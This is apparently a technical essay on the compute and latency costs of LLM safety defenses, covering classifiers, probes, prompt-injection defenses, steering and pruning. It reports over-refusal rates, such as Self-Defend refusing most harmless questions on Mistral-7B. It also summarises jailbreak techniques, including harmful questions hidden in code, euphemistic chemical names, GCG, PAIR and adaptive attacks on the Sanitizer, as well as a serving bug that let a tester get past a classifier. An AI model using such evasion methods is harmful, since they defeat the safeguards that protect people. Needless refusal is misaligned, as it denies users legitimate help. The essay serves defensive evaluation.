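*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a classifier that checks an answer while the model generates it, so users don't have to wait for the complete answer before they start reading. After each new token, the classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the server stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The classifier keeps its own KV cache, so it processes each token only once.

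The server can't take back text that the user has already seen. To measure this risk, the researchers cut off the blocked answers at the point where the classifier would have stopped them. In 1.17% of jailbreak attempts, the text before the cut contained harmful information. Delays in the serving software can let more text through. During a public test, an error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one participant appeared to have defeated the system because of it.

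Checking every token separately is also inefficient because the server has to fetch all the classifier's weights each time. Decoding is slow for the same reason. Checking a 607-token answer in groups of 16 takes 38 passes instead of 607, but the server must then either hold back up to 16 tokens or show them unchecked.

### Where the 23.7% comes from

The best-documented guard for a commercial model is the January 2025 system from Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic. It starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model uses the list to generate training examples, and the developers fine-tune classifiers on them. In the version whose cost they measured, one classifier checked the input and another checked the output. Both were based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. In automated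 tests, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Sharma and colleagues calculated this percentage from prices and did not time the system. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's traffic, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and multiplied the tokens each model would process by Anthropic's public prices. At the time, Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Haiku cost $0.80 per million input tokens. The sample would therefore cost about $67 for Sonnet and $16 for the classifiers, a ratio of just under 24%.

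Almost all of the $16 pays for the input classifier to read those 19,323 tokens, so the overhead depends heavily on the traffic. For the carpet question, with a dozen input tokens and a 300-token answer, the same calculation gives an overhead of about 6%.

### Guards that reason about a written policy

Most guards learn their policy during training, so changing it means retraining them. Some newer guards, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, take the operator's own policy as input with each request and reason about it before they classify the content. An operator can change a rule by editing the text, as with a safety prompt.

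The reasoning adds more time than the policy text, because the server can cache the policy but has to generate new reasoning for each check. Sharma and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the classifier. It wrote an average of 233 tokens of reasoning about each input and 250 about each output. Generating 233 tokens takes 6.7 seconds at Mistral-7B's measured speed. If the server waits for the verdict, the check takes nearly as long as generating an answer.

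By the same price calculation, using Sonnet as its own guard adds 89% to the cost of an average exchange if the guard doesn't reason and 100% if it does. The difference is small because the long input accounts for most of the guard's cost. On the carpet question, reasoning raises the added cost from 21% to 180%. A reasoning guard is therefore much easier to justify for a small share of suspicious requests than for all traffic.

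### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade sends every request through a cheap check and passes only the suspicious ones to an expensive check. If the cheap check costs *a* per request, the expensive one costs *b*, and the cheap check passes on a share *q* of requests, the expected cost is

*a* + *qb*.

The cascade uses less computation than running the heavier second check on everything as long as *a* is smaller than (1 − *q*)*b*. A false alarm from the lightweight first check only adds computation, since that check doesn't refuse anything by itself. Developers can therefore set it to flag requests freely, and they need to, because the second check never runs on an attack that the first one misses.

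Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used this design to replace Anthropic's earlier system. Attackers had learned to scatter a harmful question across harmless-looking computer code, or to have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". A classifier that reads only the output can't recognise such an answer, so the team first built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It took 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers.

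In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, a small classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a classifier roughly three times as large. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per input, the small one uses about 0.33, and the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, matching the share they report. Making the large classifier more efficient would save little, so they looked for a first stage that used less compute.

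### A first stage that uses the model's own activations

An external classifier processes the whole conversation again with its own weights. A linear probe instead reuses the activations that the main model calculates while it writes an answer. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks.

For a model with 46 layers of width 4,096, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many. The probe also needs no second model in memory and no prefill of its own.

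Training a probe to work during an answer is harder, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would make the probe score those highly too. Cunningham and colleagues give each position in the text a weight that grows exponentially with its score, so the harmless opening hardly affects training. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token doesn't trigger an alarm.

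In the final system, the probe passes 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides using a weighted average of both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. In tests on stored jailbreak attempts, the errors of the probe and the classifier overlapped less than those of two external classifiers, so combining them caught more attacks than either did alone.

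A developer has to train a new probe for each model because different models have different activations. Customers who use a model through an API can't see its activations, so they can't train their own probes.

### What the percentages refer to

The 2026 paper compares four systems:

| System | Computation (earlier system = 100) | Production traffic refused (%) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test queries |
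|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073 | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 | 1 | 198,000 |

The 3.5% is a share of the earlier classifiers' computation, while the 23.7% from 2025 is a share of the main model's, so the overhead did not fall from 23.7% to 3.5%. If the earlier classifiers still added about 23.7%, the new system would add about 0.8% to the main model's computation. This is a rough estimate because the classifiers and the models they guard changed between the two papers.

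The cascade also accounts for only part of the saving. Computation fell by a factor of 5.4 from the exchange classifier to the cascade of two classifiers, but newer models and more efficient serving software had already cut the large classifier's computation to a third. The cascade therefore contributed a factor of 1.8. Replacing the small classifier with a probe then cut computation by another factor of eight.

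The 0.05% refusal rate is the share of all requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the system flagged during a month-long trial, or about one in 110 of the requests that the probe passed on. It isn't directly comparable with the rise of 0.38 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, which was for a different set of rules and on a sample of 5,000 conversations. In the 2026 comparison, the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new architecture can't explain most of the apparent drop from 0.38 to 0.05.

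There is only weak evidence that the final system, which uses the least computation, is also the most robust. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found one in the final system, but they sent it far fewer queries than they sent the earlier one. At the earlier system's rate, they would expect to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The figures still suggest that the large reduction in computation didn't make the system much weaker.

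### Generating the answer several times

SmoothLLM defends against jailbreaks that depend on an exact string of characters. It makes several copies of the request, changes some characters at random in each, and has the model answer all of them. It then returns one of the answers that matches the majority decision to refuse or comply. The random changes tend to break the attack string but leave an ordinary question understandable.

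*When LLM Defenses Backfire* compares SmoothLLM with ten other defenses on six open models. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column comes from a separate set of unsafe questions.

| Defense | Input tokens | Output tokens | Time (s) | Energy (J) | Unsafe requests accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 504 | 12.48 | 3,005 | 7.5 |
| Llama Guard | 789 | 502 | 12.41 | 2,988 | 6.0 |
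| Self-Defend | 214 | 532 | 13.47 | 3,259 | 1.5 |
| Self-Exam | 624 | 560 | 13.95 | 3,360 | 7.5 |
| Intention Analysis | 579 | 634 | 16.44 | 3,868 | 2.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 404 | 3,016 | 75.18 | 17,883 | 7.0 |

The paper reports that SmoothLLM increased time and energy by more than 400%, and the table shows an increase of about 500%. Input, output, time and energy all rose about sixfold, as expected if the model wrote six answers one after another. Output tokens also rose about sixfold on the other five models.

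The copies don't depend on one another, so a server can avoid much of the delay by processing them as a batch and fetching the weights once per step for all of them. A single user would then wait little longer than for one answer, but would see no text until after the vote. On a busy server, where other users' requests already fill the batches, the sixfold work would still take up capacity.

SmoothLLM hardly reduced the number of unsafe requests that the model accepted, but the test used plainly worded questions rather than the character-based attacks that the method targets. SmoothLLM also lowered Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 81% to 55%, probably because its random changes damaged the questions.

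Self-Defend, which has the model examine the request before answering, blocked far more unsafe requests and took 8% more time. But outright refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 4.8% to 17.2% on Llama, and from 0.4% to 80.8% on Mistral-7B. As with circuit breakers in the pruning study, a method that adds little computation can still make the model much less useful.

Contrastive decoding adds a second pass through the model for every token. Si and colleagues tested a version called ROSE in the training-free study. The average reply from LLaMA2-7B took 19.31 seconds with ROSE and 8.62 seconds without it. The second pass would explain most of this increase, although a change in answer length could also contribute.

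Here too, a program can batch the two passes, which would save a single user much of the extra time. The arithmetic still doubles, and the server has to keep a second KV cache for the prompt that brings out bad behaviour.

### Protecting agents

An agent is a model that uses tools, for example to read email or make payments. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. Defenses against it have to process every tool result, so their overhead grows with the number of steps in a task.

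CaMeL, a defense from 2025, separates the user's instructions from outside data. One model turns the user's request into a program, and a custom interpreter runs the program and enforces security rules. A second model, which can't use tools, handles the untrusted text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL with its own simpler defense, the Sanitizer, in which a model rewrites each tool result to remove suspicious instructions.

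They report that CaMeL needs 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent on the median task. Their table of token counts gives different ratios:

| Defense | Median input | Median output | Mean input | Mean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,004 | 271 | 3,764 | 303 |
| CaMeL | 3,643 | 585 | 13,463 | 1,843 |
| Sanitizer | 1,030 | 723 | 2,036 | 1,675 |

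For CaMeL, the ratio of the medians is 1.8 for input and 2.2 for output. The published multiples for CaMeL may be medians of the ratios for individual tasks, which needn't equal the ratio of the medians. But the published multiples for the Sanitizer, 0.51 and 2.67, are exactly the ratios of the medians in the table, so the multiples for CaMeL and the Sanitizer aren't comparable.

The means matter more for an operator's bill, because a few long tasks account for much of the use. If output costs five times as much as input, the average task costs 4.3 times as much with CaMeL as without a defense, and twice as much with the Sanitizer. The Sanitizer's low input count is puzzling, since each extra model call should add input, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues don't explain it.

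The Sanitizer's reported 2.5-fold speed advantage over CaMeL applies to tasks under attack. Without an attack, CaMeL took only about 20% longer than the Sanitizer, averaging 32.8 seconds per task compared with 27.4. The Sanitizer more than tripled the total time for harmless tasks, from 511 seconds with no defense to 1,697.

In the standard tests, both defenses reduced successful attacks from 58% to zero. The agent completed 74% of harmless tasks with the Sanitizer, 54% with CaMeL and 83% without a defense. However, progressively stronger attacks on the Sanitizer raised the attack success rate to 30% on one group of tasks. General templates that disguise the malicious instruction as trusted information accounted for 12.5 percentage points of that, and attacks adapted to the Sanitizer added 17.5. The researchers did not try such attacks on CaMeL, whose rules don't depend on a model recognising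 a malicious instruction. CaMeL's extra overhead may therefore provide protection that the standard tests don't measure.

### Activation steering

Activation steering changes the model's activations directly, so it needs no extra tokens or passes. A developer collects activations from good and bad answers, finds the direction that best separates them, and has the server shift the activations along that direction while the model runs.

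Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested three versions of activation steering on Llama-3.3-70B. The simplest adds the same vector to every token's activations. The other two measure how far each token's activations lie along the steering direction and change only those below a threshold *m*. One moves them to a fixed target. The other, called mirroring, moves them by 2α(*m* − *p*), where *p* is their position along the direction and α sets the strength, so activations further below the threshold move more.

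| Method | Time per token (ms) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.88 | 141.7 |
| Fixed vector | 60.62 | 142.0 |
| Fixed target | 60.84 | 142.0 |
| Mirroring | 61.29 | 142.0 |

The times differ by about 1%, and the model ran slightly faster with the fixed vector than with no steering, so the differences are probably noise. Steering should add almost no time, because measuring and shifting one layer's 8,192 activations takes about 33,000 operations, while the model needs about 141 billion for each token.

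Herbster and colleagues attribute the extra 0.3 GB to the stored vector and its statistics. Temporary copies made by the software are a more likely cause, because 8,192 numbers take up only 16 KB at two bytes each. The team measured one request at a time, so the results don't show whether steering slows a server that handles many at once.

Steering can still make replies slower by making them longer. Steering the model towards compassion with a strong fixed vector increased the average answer from about 360 to 1,000 tokens, which adds 39 seconds at 61 ms per token. The researchers recommend a weaker setting, and the two selective methods didn't lengthen the answers.

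The main drawback of steering is that it can make the model's answers worse. When a system prompt told the model to deceive users, its honesty score was 24 out of 100, and steering raised it to between 62 and 77. But the fixed-target method, which did best, also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 82% to 66%. Mirroring lowered accuracy only to 79% but was the least effective at restoring honesty. These experiments tested honesty and compassion, so they don't show how well the same methods would prevent answers to dangerous requests.

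### Added safety experts

A developer can also add new weights to the model and use only some of them for each token. *UpSafe°C* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) first finds the layers whose activations best separate harmful from harmless requests. In each of these layers, it copies the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, and trains the copies, called safety experts, on harmful requests paired with safe answers. A small added component, the router, scores the original block and the copies for each token, and the model runs only the highest-scoring ones.

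Because of the router, the model stores more weights than it uses for each token. One feed-forward block of Llama-3.1-8B has 176 million weights. Adding three safety experts to each of three layers adds nine blocks, or 1.59 billion weights. This increases the number of stored weights by 20% and takes up 3.2 GB at 16 bits per weight. If the router picks two blocks per token in each of those layers, the model runs only three more blocks per token than the original. For a text of 128 tokens, this raises the number of operations from 0.965 to 1.03 trillion, or 7%, counting each multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation.

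On a set of jailbreak attempts, the share of safe answers from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 65.2% to 90.8%, compared with 77.6% for ordinary fine-tuning on safety data. Its MMLU score stayed at 71.2% after rounding, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 63.8%. Sun and colleagues counted an answer as safe unless a grading model gave it the worst of five harm ratings, so the safe answers include some that were partly harmful.

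The slowdown from the added experts depends on how many people are using the model. For one user, the card fetches only the selected experts for each new token, which is about 7% more data than before. In a large batch, different tokens may need different experts, so the card may have to fetch all nine at every step, which is 20% more data. The number of operations per token stays the same.

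## How long does building take, and how many requests repay it?

Greedy pruning takes 455 seconds on Mistral-7B. Each request is then 46 ms faster than with the uncached Goal Prioritization prompt, so the total time saved matches the pruning time after about 9,800 requests. This count leaves out the work of preparing examples, choosing settings, testing the result, and repeating much of this work for the next version of the model.

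### What published build times include

Most published build times cover one run with settings the researchers had already chosen. Zou and colleagues, for instance, report 20 minutes for circuit breakers, which is the time for 150 training steps. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports just over an hour for ordinary safety fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight model on one card, and about an hour and a half for DPO. It states that preparing the training answers requires separate work.

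That preparation can need much larger models than the one being trained. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model in 90 minutes on one RTX A6000, a workstation card. GPT-4o had written part of each of the 1,000 training examples, and a 70-billion-weight model had written much of the rest. The 90 minutes doesn't include this work, but the paper used the same examples for four models, which spreads the work across them. Pruning can't share examples like this, because it needs unsafe answers from the specific model being pruned. Like the 18 GB memory peak, the 455 seconds probably leaves out the labelling of those answers.

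The search for good settings can take several times as much GPU time as the final run. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) adds a penalty to reasoning training when it pushes a model's internal signals away from refusal. For a 3-billion-weight model, the final run took about 4 GPU-hours. Two runs that applied the penalty to fewer layers took another 8, and five runs with other penalty strengths took 20, bringing the total to 32 GPU-hours, eight times the final run alone.

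A developer could not safely have skipped that search, because the share of harmful answers varied irregularly with the strength of the penalty. The share was lowest (7.7%) with the weakest penalty and highest (18.0%) with one ten times as strong.

Si and colleagues also tried at least eight alternative pruning settings on Mistral-7B. Eight runs at 455 seconds each would take about an hour. They then used the chosen settings on the two larger models without searching again.

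Safety testing can take longer than the build. One of the attacks in the pruning study, GCG, ran for up to 500 steps per harmful request, with a search width of 512 candidate prompts. If each candidate is about 100 tokens long, attacking a single request takes about 40 minutes on an A100 running at half its peak speed, which is five times as long as greedy pruning. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports roughly 20 GPU-hours per run, a figure that unusually includes evaluation, plus about $400 in API charges for the project. A safety prompt needs testing too, so a comparison with one should count only the testing beyond what the prompt would need.

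*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) adds safety material in a training phase before fine-tuning. One fine-tuning run on a 4-billion-weight model took about 1.5 hours on four cards, and a full set of such runs for one model size took 10 to 15 hours, but the whole project took roughly 15 days. Some of that time went into comparisons that a developer adopting the finished recipe would not need to repeat.

### Why beam pruning takes hours

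On Mistral-Small, beam pruning takes 16,722 seconds and circuit breakers take 2,040, although pruning needs less peak memory. Peak memory is the most a job holds at any one moment, so a job can need little of it and still take a long time if it does a lot of work in total.

At each step, beam pruning rescores the weights of the five partly pruned models and runs up to 25 candidates on safe and unsafe examples. It handles them one at a time, which keeps memory use low but lengthens the build. Circuit breakers, by contrast, train only one version of the model.

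Larger models take longer to build because more matrices are pruned and each one takes longer. The pruning covered 27 matrices in Mistral-7B, 44 in Mistral-Nemo and 64 in Mistral-Small. Dividing the build times by these counts gives 91, 131 and 261 seconds per matrix. From the smallest model to the largest, the time per matrix rises 2.9-fold, roughly in line with the number of weights, and the number of matrices rises 2.4-fold. Together, these increases make the build time almost seven times as long.

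The search probably took more steps than the counts show. Removing a tenth of the weights in those 27 matrices deletes only about 1.1% of Mistral-7B's weights, but the search stops at 3%. Either the program pruned some matrices more than once, or the researchers kept a version from earlier in the search, as their selection procedure allowed.

On Mistral-7B, beam pruning takes 5.4 times as long as greedy pruning, close to the number of versions it keeps, so rescoring those versions probably takes most of the time. Si and colleagues note that running the search in parallel would shorten it. With five cards, Mistral-Small might take about an hour, but each card would need 48 GB of memory and the total machine time would be no lower.

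### Build times for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Recent safety runs for models of 7 to 8 billion weights range from 90 seconds to 20 hours:

| Method | Time for one run | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| SAFEPATH | 1.5 minutes | An eight-token phrase |
| R1-ACT | 90 minutes | 1,000 short examples |
| SARA | 5 GPU-hours | Its own answers, four per request |
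| Direct refusal | 7.3 hours | Refusals of harmful requests |
| SafeChain | 7.7 hours | Complete safe reasoning and answers |
| Safety-direction penalty | 20 GPU-hours | 10,000 long reasoning examples |

The amount of training text explains much of the range in build times. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to start its reasoning about harmful requests with "Let's think about safety first", which took 20 steps on the 8-billion-weight model. R1-ACT's examples average 171 tokens, compared with 1,052 for SafeChain. The examples for the safety-direction penalty average about 2,400 tokens, and the 7-billion-weight model went through them four times. Reasoning training without the penalty took about 15 hours, though, so the safety part added only about 5 hours.

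A short training run can still give effective protection. On a set of plainly harmful requests, SAFEPATH reduced the model's harmfulness score from 37.3 to 0, while direct refusal reduced it to 20.8 and SafeChain to 17.3. But SAFEPATH failed 26.3% of the time under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request.

SARA, the reinforcement learning method in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), took about 5 GPU-hours on H100 cards to train a model with 8 billion weights and about 6 to train one with 14 billion. The reward models ran on a separate machine.

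Developers of large models have published training times, but the available figures combine safety with other goals. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports roughly 80 hours on 512 H800 cards for the main training phase, or about 41,000 GPU-hours, plus 5,000 GPU-hours to create fine-tuning data. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of its 32-billion-weight reasoning model. About 9 of those days went to post-training, the stage that would include safety training. The team ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings and lost at least a day of the final reinforcement learning run to technical failures.

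### The break-even count

The number of requests after which a build has taken less time than a recurring overhead is

break-even count = build time / extra time per request.

The Goal Prioritization prompt adds 46.4 ms on Mistral-7B and 161.1 ms on Mistral-Small when it isn't cached. With caching, it adds about 15 ms over a 300-token answer on Mistral-7B and, by the same calculation, 27 ms on Mistral-Small, which has a larger KV cache.

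| Model | Method | Build time (s) | Requests to repay, uncached prompt | Requests to repay, cached prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Greedy pruning | 455 | 9,800 | 30,000 |
| | Circuit breakers | 1,200 | 26,000 | 80,000 |
| | Beam pruning | 2,457 | 53,000 | 164,000 |
| Mistral-Small | Beam pruning | 16,722 | 104,000 | 620,000 |

Circuit breakers on Mistral-Small would repay their build after about 13,000 requests, but they did not make that model measurably safer.

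With caching, it takes three times as many requests to make up the build time on Mistral-7B and six times as many on Mistral-Small. Counting preparation time matters as much, because if the whole project takes eight times as long as the final run, as it did for the 3-billion-weight model above, greedy pruning needs 78,000 requests instead of 9,800.

The prompt's effect on the length of the answer matters even more. If we count the almost 0.9 seconds that Mistral-7B takes to write the internal thoughts, greedy pruning makes up its build time after only about 500 requests. If we instead use the 0.41 seconds that the prompt added to the average reply in the training-free study, it takes about 1,100 requests. On LLaMA2-7B, replies were faster with the prompt, so no build could make up its time through faster responses.

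A built method can also lengthen answers. R1-ACT trains the model to write a sentence about whether each request is harmful. Mistral-7B takes 28.7 ms to produce one output token, nearly twice the time the cached prompt adds to an entire answer. The denominator should therefore be the difference between the times the two methods add to each request. If the built method adds more, no number of requests will make up for its build time.

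### When latency stands in for machine time

The formula divides a graphics card's time by a user's waiting time, both in seconds. The two are interchangeable only when the card handles one request at a time, because the card then serves nobody else while the user waits.

If Mistral-7B instead answers 50 requests together, each with its own copy of the cached prompt, the card reads an extra 5 GB at every decoding step, which takes about 2.5 ms. A 300-token answer therefore reaches each user about 0.75 seconds later, but the card spends that time serving all 50 requests, or 15 ms on each. The break-even count for greedy pruning is still 30,000 requests, which is its build time divided by the 15 ms of machine time per request. Dividing by the 0.75-second delay would wrongly give 600.

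The delay measured for the uncached prompt may instead be too small. On a busy card, where none of the prefill overlaps with instruction overhead, the prompt would take about 73 ms of machine time. Greedy pruning would then break even after about 6,200 requests rather than 9,800.

An operator with many simultaneous users should therefore measure how many requests the card completes per hour with and without the safety method. Dividing an hour by each count gives the average machine time per request, and the difference between the two averages is the time the method adds. If the build uses several cards, its time must also be measured in GPU-seconds.

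### Many customers, each with a fine-tuned model

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which weakens the model's refusals, and the provider then has to restore them. For these providers, whether the build time is worthwhile depends on the number of customers rather than the number of requests.

*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) prepares one repair in advance for all models that start from the same base. It imitates a customer's fine-tuning by training the base model on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples. After each update, it freezes the damaged model and trains a LoRA, the safety patch, to restore refusals without disturbing ordinary tasks. This trains the patch to work on models with different degrees of damage. When a customer's fine-tuning is finished, the provider only has to add the patch to the model's weights.

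RESTA, an earlier method, trains a deliberately unsafe model and subtracts its weights from those of the base model. The provider then adds the difference to each customer's model. This patch is quicker to prepare but takes longer to apply because it covers all the weights.

If a method takes *F* seconds once and *v* seconds per customer, TRACE overtakes it after

(1,244.86 − *F*) / (*v* − 0.41)

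customers. The times below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Once (s) | Per customer (s) | Customers until TRACE takes less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 1,244.86 | 0.41 | – |
| RESTA | 140.25 | 6.71 | 176 |
| OneShot | – | 14.99 | 86 |
| SafeDelta | 216.61 | 26.86 | 39 |
| SafeLoRA | 217.66 | 123.08 | 9 |
| EnchTable | 140.25 | 430.29 | 3 |
| SPF | – | 2,343.10 | 1 |

Li and colleagues exclude the time for loading and saving models because every method needs it. Excluding it doesn't change the break-even counts, since it would add the same time to each method, but it makes the relative saving look larger. TRACE takes 0.41 seconds, 94% less than RESTA's 6.71. If loading and saving took 30 seconds, the totals would be 30.4 and 36.7 seconds, a saving of 17%.

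The break-even counts could change considerably with the number of GPUs each step used. The experiments ran on a machine with eight H800s. If both one-time preparations used all eight and applying a patch used one, TRACE would use fewer GPU-seconds in total than RESTA only after about 1,400 customers.

Even with 1,000 customers, the difference in time is modest. By the published times, TRACE takes 28 minutes and RESTA takes 1.9 hours. TRACE's better protection is a stronger reason to choose it. After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, the Llama model gave safe answers 100% of the time with TRACE and 15% with RESTA.

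### New versions, low traffic and changing rules

Before the developer replaces the model, a build has to save at least as much time as it took. The table shows how much traffic this requires if a new model arrives every 30 days or a policy change forces a rebuild every week.

| Model and method | Monthly, uncached prompt (requests per day) | Monthly, cached prompt (requests per day) | Weekly, uncached prompt (requests per day) | Weekly, cached prompt (requests per day) |
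|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, greedy pruning | 330 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 4,300 |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 860 | 2,700 | 3,700 | 11,400 |
| Mistral-7B, beam pruning | 1,800 | 5,500 | 7,600 | 23,400 |
| Mistral-Small, beam pruning | 3,500 | 21,000 | 14,800 | 88,000 |

A card that runs Mistral-7B for one user at a time takes 8.93 seconds per answer, so it can answer about 9,700 requests a day. If circuit breakers or beam pruning must be rebuilt every week, that is too few requests for either to save as much time over a cached prompt as its build takes. A server that batches requests could handle enough.

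These figures apply only if the old recipe works on the new model. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports an attempt to build circuit breakers for Qwen-2.5-7B. The recipe for Llama barely reduced the success of attacks on Qwen. The researchers increased training from 150 steps of 16 examples to 500 steps of 64, which is 13 times as much, and tried two choices of layers, but the result was still worse than on Llama.

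At the speed that Zou and colleagues report, one run of that size would take about 4.4 hours on an A100. Compared with using the uncached prompt on Mistral-7B, a 4.4-hour build needs 345,000 requests, instead of 26,000, to save as much time as it took. A provider using TRACE must also train a new patch for each base model. If the base model changes every month, TRACE takes less time than RESTA only when at least about 176 customers fine-tune a model each month.

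With low traffic, build time takes long to recover, but it matters little. At 100 requests a day, greedy pruning on Mistral-7B takes 98 days to save as much time over the uncached prompt as its build took, and beam pruning on Mistral-Small takes almost three years. But the prompt occupies the Mistral-7B card for less than five seconds a day, and the card is idle most of the time. The developer can therefore ignore the break-even count and choose a method by its safety and over-refusal.

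If the policy changes often and the developer keeps the changeable rules in a prompt, the build saves less time on each request. With half of the 775 tokens still in an uncached prompt, the saving on Mistral-7B falls to about 23 ms per request, and greedy pruning needs about 20,000 requests to save as much time as its build took.

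## How far can published cost figures be compared?

A break-even count divides one published cost by another, so it is only as reliable as those two figures. Most papers on safety methods provide neither. In the training-free study, Si and colleagues list what each of 27 papers measured. Nineteen report neither running time nor memory use, six report only time, and two report both. By contrast, 24 test whether the method harms the model's general ability.

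| Where the method acts | Papers | Report time | Report memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Model's internals | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Output | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Papers on slow methods are hardly more likely than other papers to report running times. The survey marks six methods as needing extra passes through the model, and only two of the papers on these methods give running times. The paper on ROSE gives none, although Si and colleagues found that ROSE more than doubled the time per reply.

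RAIN has the model judge its own draft and rewrite it from an earlier point. Zhang and colleagues put its inference time at about four times normal. Si and colleagues left methods of this kind out of their tests because they took too long to run, so even a study designed to measure cost has no figures for some of the slowest methods.

### Three measurements of Goal Prioritization

Zhang and colleagues proposed Goal Prioritization but, like some others, didn't time their method. They argue that the internal thoughts are short and won't add much overhead. Other researchers have since timed it and got very different results.

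| Source | Model | What the researchers timed | Without (s) | With (s) | Change (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning study | Mistral-7B | Processing the input | 0.035 | 0.081 | +0.046 |
| Training-free study | Mistral-7B | Complete answer | 8.93 | 9.34 | +0.41 |
| Training-free study | LLaMA2-7B | Complete answer | 8.62 | 8.16 | −0.46 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Added time per request | – | – | about +7.5 |

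The two Mistral-7B figures can be reconciled. In the training-free study, answers averaged 32 tokens shorter with the prompt, which saved about 0.9 seconds. Total time still rose by 0.41 seconds, so the longer input must have added about 1.3 seconds, almost 30 times the 46 ms in the pruning study. Much of that gap comes from numerical precision. The training-free study ran the model in 32 bits, and at that precision an A100 needs at least 0.57 seconds to process the extra tokens.

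The pruning study's wording makes the mismatch hard to notice. The study defines its measure as "average inference latency", which most readers would take to mean the time for a complete answer. One table labels the column "Inference" and another "Input Time". Readers can tell only from the size of the numbers that they cover prefill alone.

The 7.5 seconds probably belong to a different method with the same name, which generates and ranks five answers. Llama-3.1-8B took 30 ms per token in the training-free study. At that speed, 7.5 seconds is enough for about 250 tokens, or four extra answers of about 60 tokens each. Answers that short are plausible if many of them are refusals.

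A developer choosing a method could therefore find papers in which "Goal Prioritization" saves half a second, adds almost no time or adds 7.5 seconds, and all of these measurements may be accurate.

### Errors in the pruning study

The pruning study reports more about cost than most papers, but its main results table and cost table give conflicting response times for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Main results, Mistral-7B (ms) | Cost table, Mistral-7B (ms) | Cost table, Mistral-Small (ms) |
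|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 70.4 | 35.0 | 70.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 70.0 | 34.5 | 70.0 |
| Goal Prioritization prompt | 231.5 | 81.4 | 231.5 |
| Beam pruning | 69.9 | 34.9 | 69.9 |
| Greedy pruning | 70.3 | 34.7 | – |

Four of the times listed for Mistral-7B in the main results table exactly match Mistral-Small's, so the table almost certainly shows the wrong model's times. The cost table is more believable because its times rise with model size and the text also gives 230 ms for Mistral-Small. The 70.3 ms for greedy pruning is harder to explain, since the paper reports no greedy run on Mistral-Small. Anyone reading only the main table would think the prompt adds 161 ms on Mistral-7B instead of 46 ms.

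The conflicting memory figures for circuit breakers, 18 GB in the main table and 36 GB in the other, matter more. If Si and colleagues swapped the main table's entries for circuit breakers and DPO, DPO needed only 18 GB, the same as pruning. Only the circuit breakers figure would then support their claim that pruning needs less memory than fine-tuning.

There are also smaller mistakes. The text says that the prompt makes the input two to three times longer, but in the training-free study it lengthened the average MT-Bench input about tenfold, from 83 to 857 tokens. The prompt's over-refusal rate on the 8-bit Mistral-7B is 48.3% in the text but 60.3% in the table.

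The formula for beam pruning also appears to have the wrong sign. It subtracts the model's loss on unsafe answers from its loss on safe ones, and the search keeps the versions with the highest result. As written, it favours models that have become worse at safe answers and better at unsafe ones. The code must have done the reverse, since the pruned models became safer, but a developer who rebuilt it from the paper would have to spot the error.

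### Where the circuit-breaker costs came from

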